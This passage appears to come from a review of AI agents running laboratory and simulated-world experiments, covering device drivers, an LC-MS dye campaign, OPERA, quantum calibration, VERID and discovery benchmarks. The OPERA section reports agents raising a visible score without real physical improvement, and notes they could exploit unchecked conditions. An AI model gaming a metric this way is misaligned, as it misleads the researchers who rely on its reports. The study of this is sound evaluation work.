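Physical mistakes are also more serious. *BioProAgent* checks an agent's plans against hardware rules because a step the model invents can damage equipment or irreversibly ruin an experiment. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) adds silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups to these risks. These are especially bad for learning because the instrument may still return a normal-looking number.

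In 2025, Liu, Li and colleagues assigned technology readiness levels 4 to 6 to agents that operate laboratory devices. On this nine-level scale, levels 1 to 3 run from basic principles to proof of concept, levels 4 to 6 from laboratory validation to demonstration, and levels 7 to 9 from a system prototype to operational use.

The largest change since then may be how devices connect. Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists*. The standard gives each device a driver with simple commands such as "read temperature" and "set temperature." Users can describe the device in plain language, and the driver turns this description into a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and its safety limits. An agent can therefore operate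 a device it has never encountered. Anthropic reports that integration now takes hours or minutes.

Early users have connected liquid handlers, robotic arms, microscopes and lasers. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that automatically restores a laser to its exact working frequency 99.3 per cent of the time. In another test, Anthropic's model Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that repeats the alignment with one command. Such scripts could form a lasting store of skills.

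The preview also showed that an agent can misinterpret error messages even when the driver delivers them correctly. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until researchers told it that the problem was physical. No driver can fix this weakness, because Claude lacked the experience to interpret the errors.

Most of these systems still belong at levels 4 to 6, though a few components, such as QuEra's laser controller, look closer to routine use. The pattern is similar in factories, where *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) placed 66 of 88 published systems at levels 4 to 6 and only eight at level 7 or above. A common driver makes a demonstration quicker to build, but a laboratory that relies on the system every day also needs it to handle practical problems such as foam.

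### The LC-MS campaign and its replays

In the Toronto study, the agent proposed the set of oxidants and doses. Chemists reviewed the design and prepared the plate by hand. The agent then chose the order of measurements, submitted them to the real instrument, interpreted the results and decided which wells to repeat. During the longest stretch without a message from a researcher, almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

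Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. Well E4, which contained the highest dose of permanganate, produced the most dye, about 30 per cent of the theoretical yield. The other oxidants each produced at most about 8 per cent as much. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and the researchers confirmed it by synthesizing a pure sample. A separate analysis in the instrument maker's software also found permanganate far ahead. The chemists ran each condition only once, and the next three oxidants were too close to rank.

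The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the software blocked or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| A researcher had not yet enabled agent execution | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

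The first refusal shows that permission had a real effect. The agent tried to inject a sample, failed, and posted a request for a researcher to enable execution. The other refusals mostly prevented wasted effort and conflicts. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget, so the campaign did not test its checks on methods and budget.

The campaign also did not test how well the agent chooses experiments. Soon after approving it, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well, so the agent would find the best one regardless of the order it chose. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues therefore replayed the saved data, replacing the instrument with a simulator that returned a well's real LC-MS file only when the agent selected that well. The agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 5, completed 23 such campaigns with budgets of 1 to 28 injections.

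With one or two injections, the agent never identified E4 as the best condition. With four, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it succeeded every time. It typically measured E4 at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the one campaign with 28 injections, however, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached E4 only at injection 21, apparently because it had enough injections to measure everything.

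A random order is also a weak baseline on a plate with such a clear pattern. At every dose, permanganate produced at least three times as much dye as any other oxidant. A fixed schedule could therefore measure all six oxidants at one dose and then test the best one at the other three. It would reach E4 by the ninth injection at the latest, or by the sixth if it started with the highest dose. The researchers acknowledge that fixed schedules and standard optimizers could exploit the plate's structure, and they leave that comparison for future work.

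The replays show that the agent can make sensible choices on a small budget, but not whether it learned anything it could use elsewhere, because every campaign used the same plate.

### OPERA: when the score rises and the experiment does not improve

Two of the oxidant mixtures on the dye plate, both based on bleach, used up nearly all the p-toluidine but made little dye. An agent that judged wells by how much starting material had disappeared would have picked a poor condition. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error in optical experiments, where an agent repeatedly adjusts a procedure to raise a score.

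The agent works on three optics tasks. In beam shaping, it adjusts a phase mask, which delays some parts of a light beam more than others, until the light forms a target pattern. In structured-light reconstruction, a projector casts patterns on an object and the agent works out the object's three-dimensional shape from camera images. In interferometry, overlapping light waves produce bright and dark fringes, and the agent uses them to work out how far one wave has shifted relative to the other.

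OPERA represents each possible action as a typed operator. Some operators take measurements or modulate the light, which uses up part of a fixed budget of camera frames, projected patterns or mask trials. Others reconstruct or analyze data already recorded, without using any of that budget. The agent can pick an operator from a library, combine several or write a new one from permitted steps, and the software checks each proposal before running it. In the simulations, for example, the software accepted a sequence of operators only if light had an unbroken path from the source through the sample to the detector.

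After each action, the agent receives a performance score and a set of residuals. Each residual measures how far the observations depart from one physical condition. In interferometry, residuals show how well the recorded fringes fit the measurement model. In structured-light reconstruction, they identify unusable depth readings and gaps in coverage. If the reconstruction score were the average quality of the accepted points, the agent could raise it by discarding the difficult parts of the object, but the coverage residual would reveal the gap.

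The researchers also used a third measure, hidden from the agent, to judge whether the experiment had really improved. It compared the agent's result with the true shape, phase map or light pattern. They counted a false gain whenever the visible score rose by more than its normal measurement variation but the hidden measure of physical performance did not.

In the main comparison, agents received either the score alone or the score with residuals, and the operators and budgets stayed the same. The comparison covered 7,486 valid decisions on 90 problems, with four language models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Max and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude worked on a smaller, separate set of problems, and the researchers left it out of the paired comparisons between models. Between 23.6 and 39.0 per cent of decisions produced a false gain with the score alone, compared with 0.9 to 1.9 per cent with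 residuals. The difference persisted across 25 combinations of tolerances for both measures, and when the researchers switched GPT-5.1's reasoning mode on or off.

Residuals also helped agents reach the physical target and stay there. On 270 separate test problems, agents with residuals did so in 75.8 per cent of cases, using an average of 61.7 per cent of the budget. Four other strategies succeeded in 33.9 to 60.1 per cent of cases and used 70.8 to 86.0 per cent of the budget. One of the four gave the agent fake residuals, with the same number of values and the same statistical distribution but no connection to the experiment. This control rules out the possibility that agents do better simply because they have more numbers to read.

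In structured-light reconstruction, agents given residuals picked the operator with the largest physical benefit in only 34 per cent of decisions, up from 2 per cent without them. When Xu and colleagues compared OPERA with stronger competitors, including constrained Bayesian optimization and a fixed rule that used the same residuals, it kept an advantage only on problems whose conditions had shifted from the familiar ones. Good physical checks may therefore matter more than the language model that uses them when conditions are familiar.

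The agents made all these decisions in digital twins, detailed simulations of the equipment in which the true answer is available for every decision. The very low rate of false gains is therefore a simulation result. The researchers transferred selected procedures to three real optical instruments, and repeated experiments on the structured-light instrument confirmed that the chosen procedure needed fewer projected patterns. Someone had to decide which physical conditions the residuals would check, and an agent could still exploit any condition left unchecked.

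OPERA lets the agent extend its own tools by adding valid new operators to a library for later decisions. In a separate test, 53 of 60 planned attempts to generate a new strategy produced one that ran, and validation rejected every faulty example the researchers had planted. But the main comparisons held the library constant to isolate the effect of feedback, so they measure how well an agent decides with better information and provide little evidence about whether a library built on earlier problems would help with new ones.

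### Calibrating a quantum processor

A superconducting quantum processor needs frequent adjustment, which is more routine work. Physicists must find the right control pulses for each quantum bit (qubit) and for operations on pairs of qubits. Each measurement produces a plot, and physicists decide what to do next from its shape. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, a team of language-model agents built to do this work on a processor at Oxford.

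One agent breaks a written procedure into stages, each with a single experiment and a plain-language rule for choosing the next stage, such as widening the frequency range if no peak appears. Translation agents turn the instruction for each stage into code that operates the equipment. Inspection agents look at the resulting plot, using example figures supplied by physicists, and write a short report. The first agent reads this report, updates the settings if necessary and moves to the next stage. Because it doesn't need to reread the whole history, it can keep going through long procedures.

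On 80 test instructions covering eight kinds of experiment, the translation agents chose the right experiment more often than a standard method that retrieves relevant documentation for the model. On the real processor, the agents then worked for hours and produced entangled states, in which the measurement results of several qubits are linked more closely than classical physics allows. Producing these states is a demanding test of the calibration because a badly tuned qubit spoils them. Cao and colleagues report that the agents performed as well as expert scientists.

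The agents' skill came largely from people, who wrote the experiment code, the instructions and the guidance for reading plots, and can update all three whenever the laboratory changes. Each run leaves the processor better tuned, but there is no obvious reason the agents would calibrate a second processor any better with the same instructions and examples.

### VERID and the false myoglobin binder

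In October 2026, Google Research made a stronger claim about learning in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, a post by Pooja Rao, Petar Sirkovic and Annalisa Pawlosky. The post describes agents that design molecules and test them with laboratory robots. According to the post, the agents "learn how to learn" in these cycles of design and testing, and eventually discovered proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets.

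The robots work through a system called VERID, which Zhang Mengran (2026) describes in *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* ("Designing, experimenting and correcting errors, all by itself"), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* about Google's post. VERID maintains a digital twin of the robot's workbench that records the arm's position, the liquid in each well, the reagents and the remaining pipette tips. Before sending a command, it checks for problems such as a collision, a pipette that would draw air or a container of the wrong type. It also saves video and a log of the robot's actions, so researchers can trace an odd result to what happened on the bench.

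A measurement can pass all of these checks and still not mean what the agent thinks it means. In one campaign, the agent searched for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. It seemed to find a better binder, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not bind specifically to myoglobin. A molecule can produce a signal by sticking to something else, such as the surface that holds the target. The agent then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

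This is a good example of a closed loop correcting an error. Without the control, the agent would have saved a false success and based its next designs on it. The revised rules may also apply to other proteins. But Zhang's account gives no figures for either round, and any improvement in the second could come from the new rules, more data on myoglobin or luck. Only tests on new targets could support the claim of "learning how to learn." Google describes the system as a research prototype, and people still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot.

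### When the robot drops the right weight

The LC-MS agent could rely on an autosampler that almost always puts the needle in the right place. A general-purpose robot arm is less dependable, so *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for robots in simulated laboratories, scores the choice of an action separately from its execution.

One of its tasks is to bring the load on a balance to a target by adding standard weights. If the target is 200 grams and the balance reads 150, the robot should add 50. If it drops the weight beside the pan, the reading stays at 150 and it should try again, even if its plan already records the step as complete. A system driven by a GPT model chose the correct weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. It was also slow to decide. Several vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements,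 sometimes moved a weight successfully but chose the wrong one.

Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 50 to 94 per cent. Even 80 per cent would be a serious limitation for a long experiment, because the robot would complete a procedure with five independent weighings only about a third of the time.

An agent that learns from results should respond differently to failures of execution and failures of reasoning. If it drops a weight, it should improve its grip or check the balance before continuing, but if it makes a wrong choice, it should revise its reasoning. If its record contains only "experiment failed," it may abandon a correct hypothesis because of a gripper error. *Labference* can help find the cause by returning to the same point in a task and giving the robot one kind of help, such as the correct next step or the exact location of an object,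 to see whether it then succeeds.

### Permissions and hazardous materials

Human-set limits are most useful against errors that someone can describe in advance. A list of approved methods prevents an agent from inventing its own temperature or pressure settings. A cap on volume or number of runs stops a faulty loop from using up a toxic reagent or overfilling a waste container. A reservation system keeps one agent from moving a robot arm while another is using it. Small quantities also reduce the harm from unforeseen mistakes. Each dye reaction took place in 0.2 millilitres of liquid, so a spill would have been minor.

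These limits work best in software that the agent cannot change. A language model may overlook or misread a written instruction such as "never heat above 60 °C". *PACE-SIMS* therefore places its limits on motion, scan counts and permitted operations in the control program. *BioProAgent* passes each plan through a fixed sequence of checks before execution. The Toronto agent can propose an injection but cannot access the instrument directly.

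Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues state that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. This mattered little in their study, because people had prepared the plate and the agent only measured it, but the researchers now want the agent to choose new reactions as well. Bleach, one of their reagents, gives off toxic chlorine gas when it meets acid. If both were on an approved list, the commands to add them could pass every check even though mixing them is dangerous. The researchers suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent, El Agente Seguro, to assess hazards before a person approves the limits. That assessment would also depend on accurate labels, because if a well were wrongly labeled as water, the software would approve anything that is safe to add to water.

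The Toronto system's emergency stop blocks new submissions until a person releases it, but the researchers did not use it during the physical campaign. They also did not test a case in which a dangerous reading pauses the work and calls for a human decision. Blocking new commands would be enough for a queue of LC-MS samples, but a reaction that is already overheating needs cooling, ventilation or another physical safeguard that works without the agent.

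The campaign also revealed a way around the limits. When the researcher decided to measure every well, the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the injection limit was raised from 20 to 30 directly in the campaign record, without formal approval. The higher limit did no harm because the campaign ended after 20 injections. But the same shortcut could be used to raise the volume limit for a hazardous reagent without anyone reviewing the danger.

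## Experiments in simulated worlds with hidden laws

Experiments in a simulated laboratory cannot release toxic gases such as chlorine. Because researchers write the simulation's laws, they can also check whether an agent's final hypothesis is true, which is rarely possible for an open scientific question. They usually hide a rule in the simulation, let the agent run a limited number of experiments, and compare its final hypothesis with the rule.

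### A law, a budget and a score

NewtonBench has 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the benchmark systematically alters well-known laws while keeping the physical dimensions consistent, so that memorized physics is little help. In the gravitation tasks, the agent sets two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. If the hidden force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square, doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, not a quarter, and an agent that relies on Newton's law will be wrong. An agent that varies only the masses will never notice the difference, because both laws predict that doubling a mass doubles the force.

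Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, set out the problem formally. Let f₀ be the hidden law. A hypothesis h is a program that predicts a result from the settings of an experiment, and running experiment x gives result y with probability P(y | x, f₀). The agent proposes hypotheses and runs experiments within a budget B, then submits a final hypothesis ĥ. Its aim is to minimize

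E[δ(ĥ, f₀)],

where δ measures how far the hypothesis is from the truth and E is the average over the runs that chance could produce.

Researchers can define δ in several ways. They may test the formula's numerical predictions on new inputs (5,000 per law in NewtonBench) or check whether the formula has the right form, regardless of the values of its constants. The second measure is called symbolic accuracy, and a language model usually judges it. A formula can pass the first test and fail the second if it matches the law only within the tested range.

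Low error on new inputs shows that the agent has gained knowledge, since it started without knowing the law. Most of these tests erase the agent's notes before the next world, so they don't show whether it has become more capable.

### Chosen experiments against fixed data

Several laws may fit a fixed table of data equally well. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, describe a system that looks for experiments on which such laws disagree. A small language model writes candidate laws in batches of five until new batches stop changing the mix, or until it has written 20. A larger model then picks a leading law, some alternatives and promising ranges for the next experiment. Within those ranges, ordinary code scores each possible experiment x by

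Δ(x) = standard deviation of log₁₀ f₁(x), …, log₁₀ f_K(x),

where f_k(x) is the result that candidate k predicts. Take an inverse-square and an inverse-cube law of gravitation, both fitted to a force measured at distance 1. They agree there, so Δ is zero. At distance 10 their predictions differ tenfold and Δ is 0.5, so the system would measure at distance 10. Like the expected information gain, this score is zero when all the hypotheses predict the same result. But it ignores measurement noise and treats every candidate as equally plausible.

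The system updates its data after each experiment and periodically refits the candidate laws. It also refits the best law to random resamples of the data to check whether the predictions are stable. Once this check gives a confidence above 0.9, the system switches from experiments that distinguish between rival laws to experiments that estimate the constants more precisely.

Kabra and colleagues compared LLM-AutoSciLab with other methods that had the same number of experiments per task. They used NewtonBench and 57 simulated enzymes. Each enzyme's reaction rate depends on some of seven variables, and the agent has to find out which. LLM-AutoSciLab ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

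| Method | Source of data | NewtonBench, right form | NewtonBench, accurate fit | Enzymes, right form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR, a formula-fitting program | Fixed in advance | 24.1% | 74.5% | 7.9% |
| Bayesian optimization | Chosen with a statistical model | 24.5% | 68.5% | 5.3% |
| Bayesian experimental design | Chosen to separate a fixed list of laws | 11.1% | 63.9% | 31.6% |
| Language model alone | Chosen by the model | 6.5% | 7.4% | 0% |
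| LLM-AutoSciLab | Chosen to separate the laws it proposes | 67.6% | 81.5% | 35.1% |

PySR's two NewtonBench scores show how often an equation fits the data accurately but is the wrong law. Choosing experiments was not enough in itself, since Bayesian optimization chose its own and still found the right form about as rarely as PySR did with fixed data. The goal used to choose experiments seems to matter more. On the easiest enzymes, Bayesian experimental design scored 77.8 per cent and LLM-AutoSciLab 55.6 per cent, because the hand-written list used by Bayesian experimental design covers the standard mechanisms. On the hardest enzymes, Bayesian experimental design scored zero and LLM-AutoSciLab scored 42.9 per cent.

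LLM-AutoSciLab also differs from PySR in using a language model to propose laws, so how much the choice of experiments contributed cannot be determined from the table alone. Removing the disagreement score is a more direct test, and it made the system do substantially worse on all the benchmarks. Kabra and colleagues estimate that the best competing methods that choose experiments need 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match the full system. The enzyme part of this estimate is uncertain because the paper gives the system's budget as 20 experiments in one place and 60 in another.

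A more serious problem is that information about the true law may have helped the system. Its memory can include a candidate's error against that law, measured partway through a run. If an earlier candidate scored clearly better on this measure, the system keeps it as the final answer. A scientist has no such score, and the descriptions of the competing methods do not mention one. The 67.6 per cent may therefore overstate what the system could discover unaided.

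Well-chosen experiments help only an agent that can interpret them. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test of 11 models in worlds with unfamiliar physics, open-source models did about as well with random experiments as with ones they designed. *Unsatz* (2026) tested more directly whether bad data or bad hypotheses caused 490 failed attempts, by fitting the true law, with its coefficients left unknown, to the experiments each agent had run. In 268 cases the fitted law passed the hidden tests, so the agent had enough data but the wrong equation. For worlds that a GPT model had solved, the researchers also refitted the failed agents' equations to GPT's experiments, and only 11 of 197 then passed.

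### EpiCompass: keeping an account of every hypothesis

Yu and colleagues found that, on NewtonBench and a version of the enzyme tasks, agents that simply alternate between reasoning and acting averaged at most 1.2 rounds of proposing hypotheses before submitting an answer. Some misread their own data, and others kept a hypothesis after noticing that the data conflicted with it.

EpiCompass, the harness that Yu and colleagues built in response, keeps a tree of hypotheses. Whenever the agent runs an experiment, code checks every hypothesis against all the data so far and labels each result as support, conflict or neutral. The language model then assigns each hypothesis a degree of belief, and these must add up to 1. EpiCompass also lists gaps in the investigation. In the gravitation example, a gap would be that the agent has never varied the distance, or that no experiment so far distinguishes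 the square law from the cube law.

When the agent chooses to propose a hypothesis, the model writes four candidates. It selects one that fits the evidence and opens a promising new direction. The first time the agent submits an answer, EpiCompass shows it the whole tree, and the agent can revise the answer, run more experiments or submit it unchanged.

The researchers compared EpiCompass with the plain agent and two other methods. One writes four candidates but keeps no tree, and the other tries to falsify the agent's hypothesis before submission. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

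| Tasks and language model | Plain agent | Better of the two other methods | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| NewtonBench, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| NewtonBench, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Enzymes, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 64.2 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Enzymes, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 87.7 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Enzymes, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1 | 70.4 | 85.2 |

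EpiCompass led in all six comparisons. Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the smallest lead on the 81 enzyme tasks, 2.4 points, amounts to about two tasks. The NewtonBench results are more reliable because they come from 648 or 972 trials per model. The enzyme scores are not comparable with those of Kabra and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues' agents received a list of possible mechanisms and could pass with a less exact fit.

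To find the source of the gains, the researchers removed parts of EpiCompass one after another, using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Removing the belief updates lowered scores by 3.2 points on NewtonBench and 11.1 on the enzymes. Removing the final review as well lowered them by another 3.1 and 3.7 points. Then removing the choice among candidates lowered the NewtonBench score by a further 6.8 points but did not change the enzyme score. The share of NewtonBench runs in which the agent kept a hypothesis despite recognizing a conflict fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent with the full system.

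In the DiscoverPhysics worlds, EpiCompass greatly improved prediction but not explanation. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, its error on new trajectories was 0.012, compared with 0.074 for the next-best method. Its written explanations scored 0.506 out of 1, compared with 0.539 for the plain agent. Only 5 of its 33 runs met the standard for both prediction and explanation. An agent can evidently find a program that predicts motion without being able to explain what causes it.

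### DiscoveryWorld and its three scores

*DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is the first simulated environment meant to cover the whole research process. An agent walks around a small text-based world, picks up objects, uses instruments and talks to other characters. The 120 tasks cover eight subjects and range from dating ancient objects to finding out why space colonists get sick. Each subject has three difficulty levels (Easy, Normal and Challenge).

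In a subject called Reactor Lab, the agent has to tune reactors to the resonance frequencies of their crystals. The frequency depends on a property such as density or temperature, and the agent has to find out which property matters and what the formula is. DiscoveryWorld gives three scores for this:

- Task completion records whether the agent activated the reactors.
- The procedure score gives partial credit for useful steps, such as examining each crystal with the right instrument.
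- The knowledge score depends on what the agent wrote down, such as that frequency = 96 × density + 102.

The separate knowledge score shows when a task was completed by luck or exhaustive search. Eleven scientists with a master's degree or doctorate tried the Normal and Challenge tasks and completed 66 per cent on average, but scored only 55 per cent for knowledge. Some of those who got stuck in Reactor Lab tried every possible frequency, much like the detergent maker's agent with its 96 wells.

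In 2024, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o did much worse. The best of three completed 38 per cent of Easy tasks and 18 per cent of Challenge tasks, and none completed any Reactor Lab task. They could often use an instrument or fetch an object when that was the whole task, so they struggled mainly with combining such steps into an investigation.

### EvoBelief: beliefs that have to pass a test

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, returned to Reactor Lab with an agent whose beliefs can outlast a single task. (This is a different group from Wang, Li and colleagues in the theory section.) EvoBelief writes each belief in the form

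C ∧ A ⇒ Y,

which means that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, result Y will follow. One example concerns a compound that the language model expects to survive up to 120 °C. When the compound breaks down at 100 °C, the agent may suspect the temperature, the heating time or the vessel, and it records each suspicion as a separate belief. Each record also says how to test the belief and in which cases it has held so far.

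A later task may happen to test one of the agent's beliefs, or the agent may run an experiment to test it. Experiments use up its limited actions, so it runs one only if the result could change what it does next. It decides in advance what would count for or against the belief. The result may also be inconclusive, for example if the sample never reached the intended temperature.

EvoBelief normally turns a belief into a rule after the belief has held for at least two different objects in at least two separate episodes. The surprise that first suggested the belief does not count. Only rules may change the agent's predictions and plans. If later evidence contradicts a rule, EvoBelief first narrows it to the cases where it still holds, then suspends it, and retires it when no evidence supports it any longer. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

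Each DiscoveryWorld task is one long episode, so there EvoBelief accepts a law after one successful prediction about a crystal it has set aside. In one Normal instance it arrived at

frequency = 99.01 × density + 102.24.

The law predicted a frequency of 6,172.69 hertz for the crystal the agent had set aside, which had a density of 61.31. The reactor activates within 2 hertz of the true frequency, and it activated when the agent set it to 6,173 hertz. By then the experiments had ruled out 14 rival laws, and the agent used the law that remained to tune the target reactor.

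Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 12 new instances of each kind, with one attempt per instance. The baselines were a plain agent, another agent that learns a world model (WorldEvolver), and DiscoveryWorld's Hypothesizer.

| Tasks | EvoBelief completed | Best baseline completed | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Lab, Normal | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 83.3 | 58.3 to 100 |
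| Reactor Lab, Challenge | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 58.3 | 33.3 to 83.3 |
| Plant Nutrients, Normal | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 25.0 | −16.7 to 66.7 |
| Plant Nutrients, Challenge | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 8.3 | −16.7 to 33.3 |

The difference in Reactor Lab is large enough to be convincing even with 12 instances. The baselines scored 65 to 74 per cent on procedure but zero on knowledge, so they carried out many of the right steps without finding the law. EvoBelief scored 79 per cent on knowledge in the Normal tasks and 63 per cent in the Challenge tasks.

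In Plant Nutrients, where the agent has to discover which soil nutrients a plant needs, both intervals for the difference in task completion include zero, so EvoBelief may be no better than the best baseline at completing the task. It did learn more, with knowledge scores of 75 and 33 per cent against at most 17 and 0 for the baselines, and the intervals for these differences exclude zero.

Some of the success comes from code that the researchers wrote for DiscoveryWorld. The baselines ran without this code, which fits candidate laws to the measurements, sets up experiments and turns an accepted law into a plan. The first version for Plant Nutrients completed none of six trial instances. Wang and colleagues then repaired the code, froze it and ran the reported test on fresh instances. The test was fair, but a new subject might need similar repairs.

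### Do the lessons carry over?

A law learned on some reactor instances did not replace experiments on new ones. EvoBelief started with such a law and attempted ten new instances without experimenting, but completed none of them. It could identify the relevant property but not the coefficients, which differ between instances.

General rules carried over better in ALFWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. EvoBelief kept its rules through 134 tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 66.4 per cent of them, compared with 42.5 per cent for the same agent without learned rules, a difference of 23.9 points (95 per cent interval 16.4 to 31.3). More than 80 per cent of the decisions that used a rule were made in a different type of task from the one where the agent had confirmed it. This is close to the comparison needed to show a capability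 gain, although household chores are very different from research. The advantage also depends on what else the agent remembers. When GPT-5.4 agents could look up past episodes, EvoBelief led WorldEvolver by only 4.5 points (interval −3.0 to 12.7).

*Unsatz* includes a similar test with scientific laws. Agents that had a correct program for one world solved a related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In a control world with a different mechanism, the two groups solved 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. Some agents had discovered the program themselves, and others had received it from the researchers. Better agents were more likely to have discovered it, which could explain part of the difference in the related world. The control world can't settle whether it does, because both groups almost always failed there.

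### From brittle exploration to the models of 2026

Earlier models were better at choosing a single test than at learning from a series of them. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues first reported on this in December 2024, in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, and later added models from 2025. In a simple game, the models had to find out which feature of an object, such as being blue, earned a reward. Most chose objects almost as efficiently as an ideal strategy, but most did clearly worse when the reward depended on two features.

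A harder game, Alchemy, requires learning across trials. Potions change stones into more or less valuable forms by hidden rules that stay the same for ten trials. Without help, none of four models scored significantly better in the last five trials than in the first five, though Gemini 2.5 did well from the start and had little room to improve. Three of the four improved when asked to write a summary after every trial. When the rules changed without warning, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered if they had summaries and some background information, but their scores collapsed without this help. Each condition had only ten episodes, so small improvements could have gone unnoticed.

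Later models can discover much more, though not reliably. In *Unsatz*, the GPT model solved 39 of 64 deterministic worlds and Claude solved 31, while older formula-fitting methods and neural networks together solved 14. The strongest models in *DiscoverPhysics* passed about half of its worlds and repeatedly failed when they had to infer something unseen, such as a hidden kind of particle or an extra dimension. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), ten agents built on recent models that process images and text each tried seven DiscoveryWorld tasks once. Several solved the archaeology and chemistry tasks, but at most one solved Plant Nutrients.

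*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tests whether agents in the video game Minecraft can discover how something works and then apply what they learned. The best models succeeded in 26 per cent of cases. Weaker models mostly failed to apply what they knew, while the strongest were increasingly limited by not noticing what they still had to find out.

### What a simulator makes easy, and what it leaves out

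Simulated worlds allow controls that would be expensive or impossible in a laboratory. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses one room that obeys ordinary physics and 14 others that each change one law, so any new law an agent reports in the ordinary room is a false alarm. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a scripted solver succeeds 92 per cent of the time at the harder levels, so impossible tasks can't explain why the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeds only 34 per cent of the time.

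Wang and colleagues tested what active experiments contribute, using grid puzzles in MiniGrid where the agent has to find the key that opens a door. EvoBelief solved 79.2 per cent of 240 episodes, but only 0.4 per cent when it could not run experiments. In another control, where every color and room was renamed, it still solved 80.8 per cent, so it was not relying on familiar names.

MiniGrid is also unusual in testing drift. The working key changes without warning halfway through, and EvoBelief then retires its old rule and learns a new one. But this is a single abrupt change. Gradual drift, such as a heating block whose temperature drifts by a tenth of a degree each day, would be much harder to notice.

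Most of these experiments also lack noise. Yu and colleagues ran NewtonBench and the enzyme tasks without random measurement error, as did Kabra and colleagues in their main comparisons. When Kabra and colleagues added noise to simulated gene networks, LLM-AutoSciLab still found many individual links, but it recovered a much smaller share of the networks exactly. EvoBelief failed seven Reactor Lab instances, including all five in which the important property was a radiation reading with a random background.

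Experiments in deterministic worlds may also understate the value of careful checking. In MiniGrid, EvoBelief did about as well when it could act on a rule after a single success (68.3 per cent) as when it needed independent confirmation (69.6 per cent). Actions there always have the same effect, so one success is nearly as informative as two. In a laboratory, a chance reading can look like a discovery, so skipping the second test could lead an agent to accept a false rule.

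Agents in simulated worlds seldom face a cause that nobody has listed. The enzyme tasks list seven variables, and the law depends on only some of them. Temperature and acidity also shift the measured rates by about 5 per cent. Yu and colleagues knew this, so they let EpiCompass count a prediction as supported if it came within 6 per cent. An agent studying the real amylase would not know how large such disturbances are, or about unlisted causes such as water evaporating from the wells at the edge of the plate.

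The other large omission is broken equipment. EvoBelief automatically discards errors from its software interface, so they never count as evidence about the world. A real instrument may fail without reporting an error. In the Toronto dye experiment, the agent needed the reference compound to recognize the two failed transfers.

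## Demonstrations in physical laboratories

In a physical laboratory, unlike in a simulated world, nobody knows the answer in advance, so a group demonstrating a discovery loop has to show both that the loop ran and that its conclusion is correct. Showing that the conclusion is correct has sometimes been harder. The human role also varies widely among demonstrations described as "autonomous". In some, people chose only a broad theme, while in others they did all the bench work.

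### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Adam, which Ross King and colleagues built in the 2000s, investigated what yeast genes do. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) credits King with the concept of a general-purpose robot scientist. Biochemists knew of some reactions in yeast cells without knowing which genes code for the enzymes responsible. Adam's software contained a logical model of yeast metabolism, which listed known genes, enzymes and compounds and how they connect. For each enzyme whose gene was unknown, the software looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar ones. Each match gave a hypothesis of the form "gene G codes for enzyme E."

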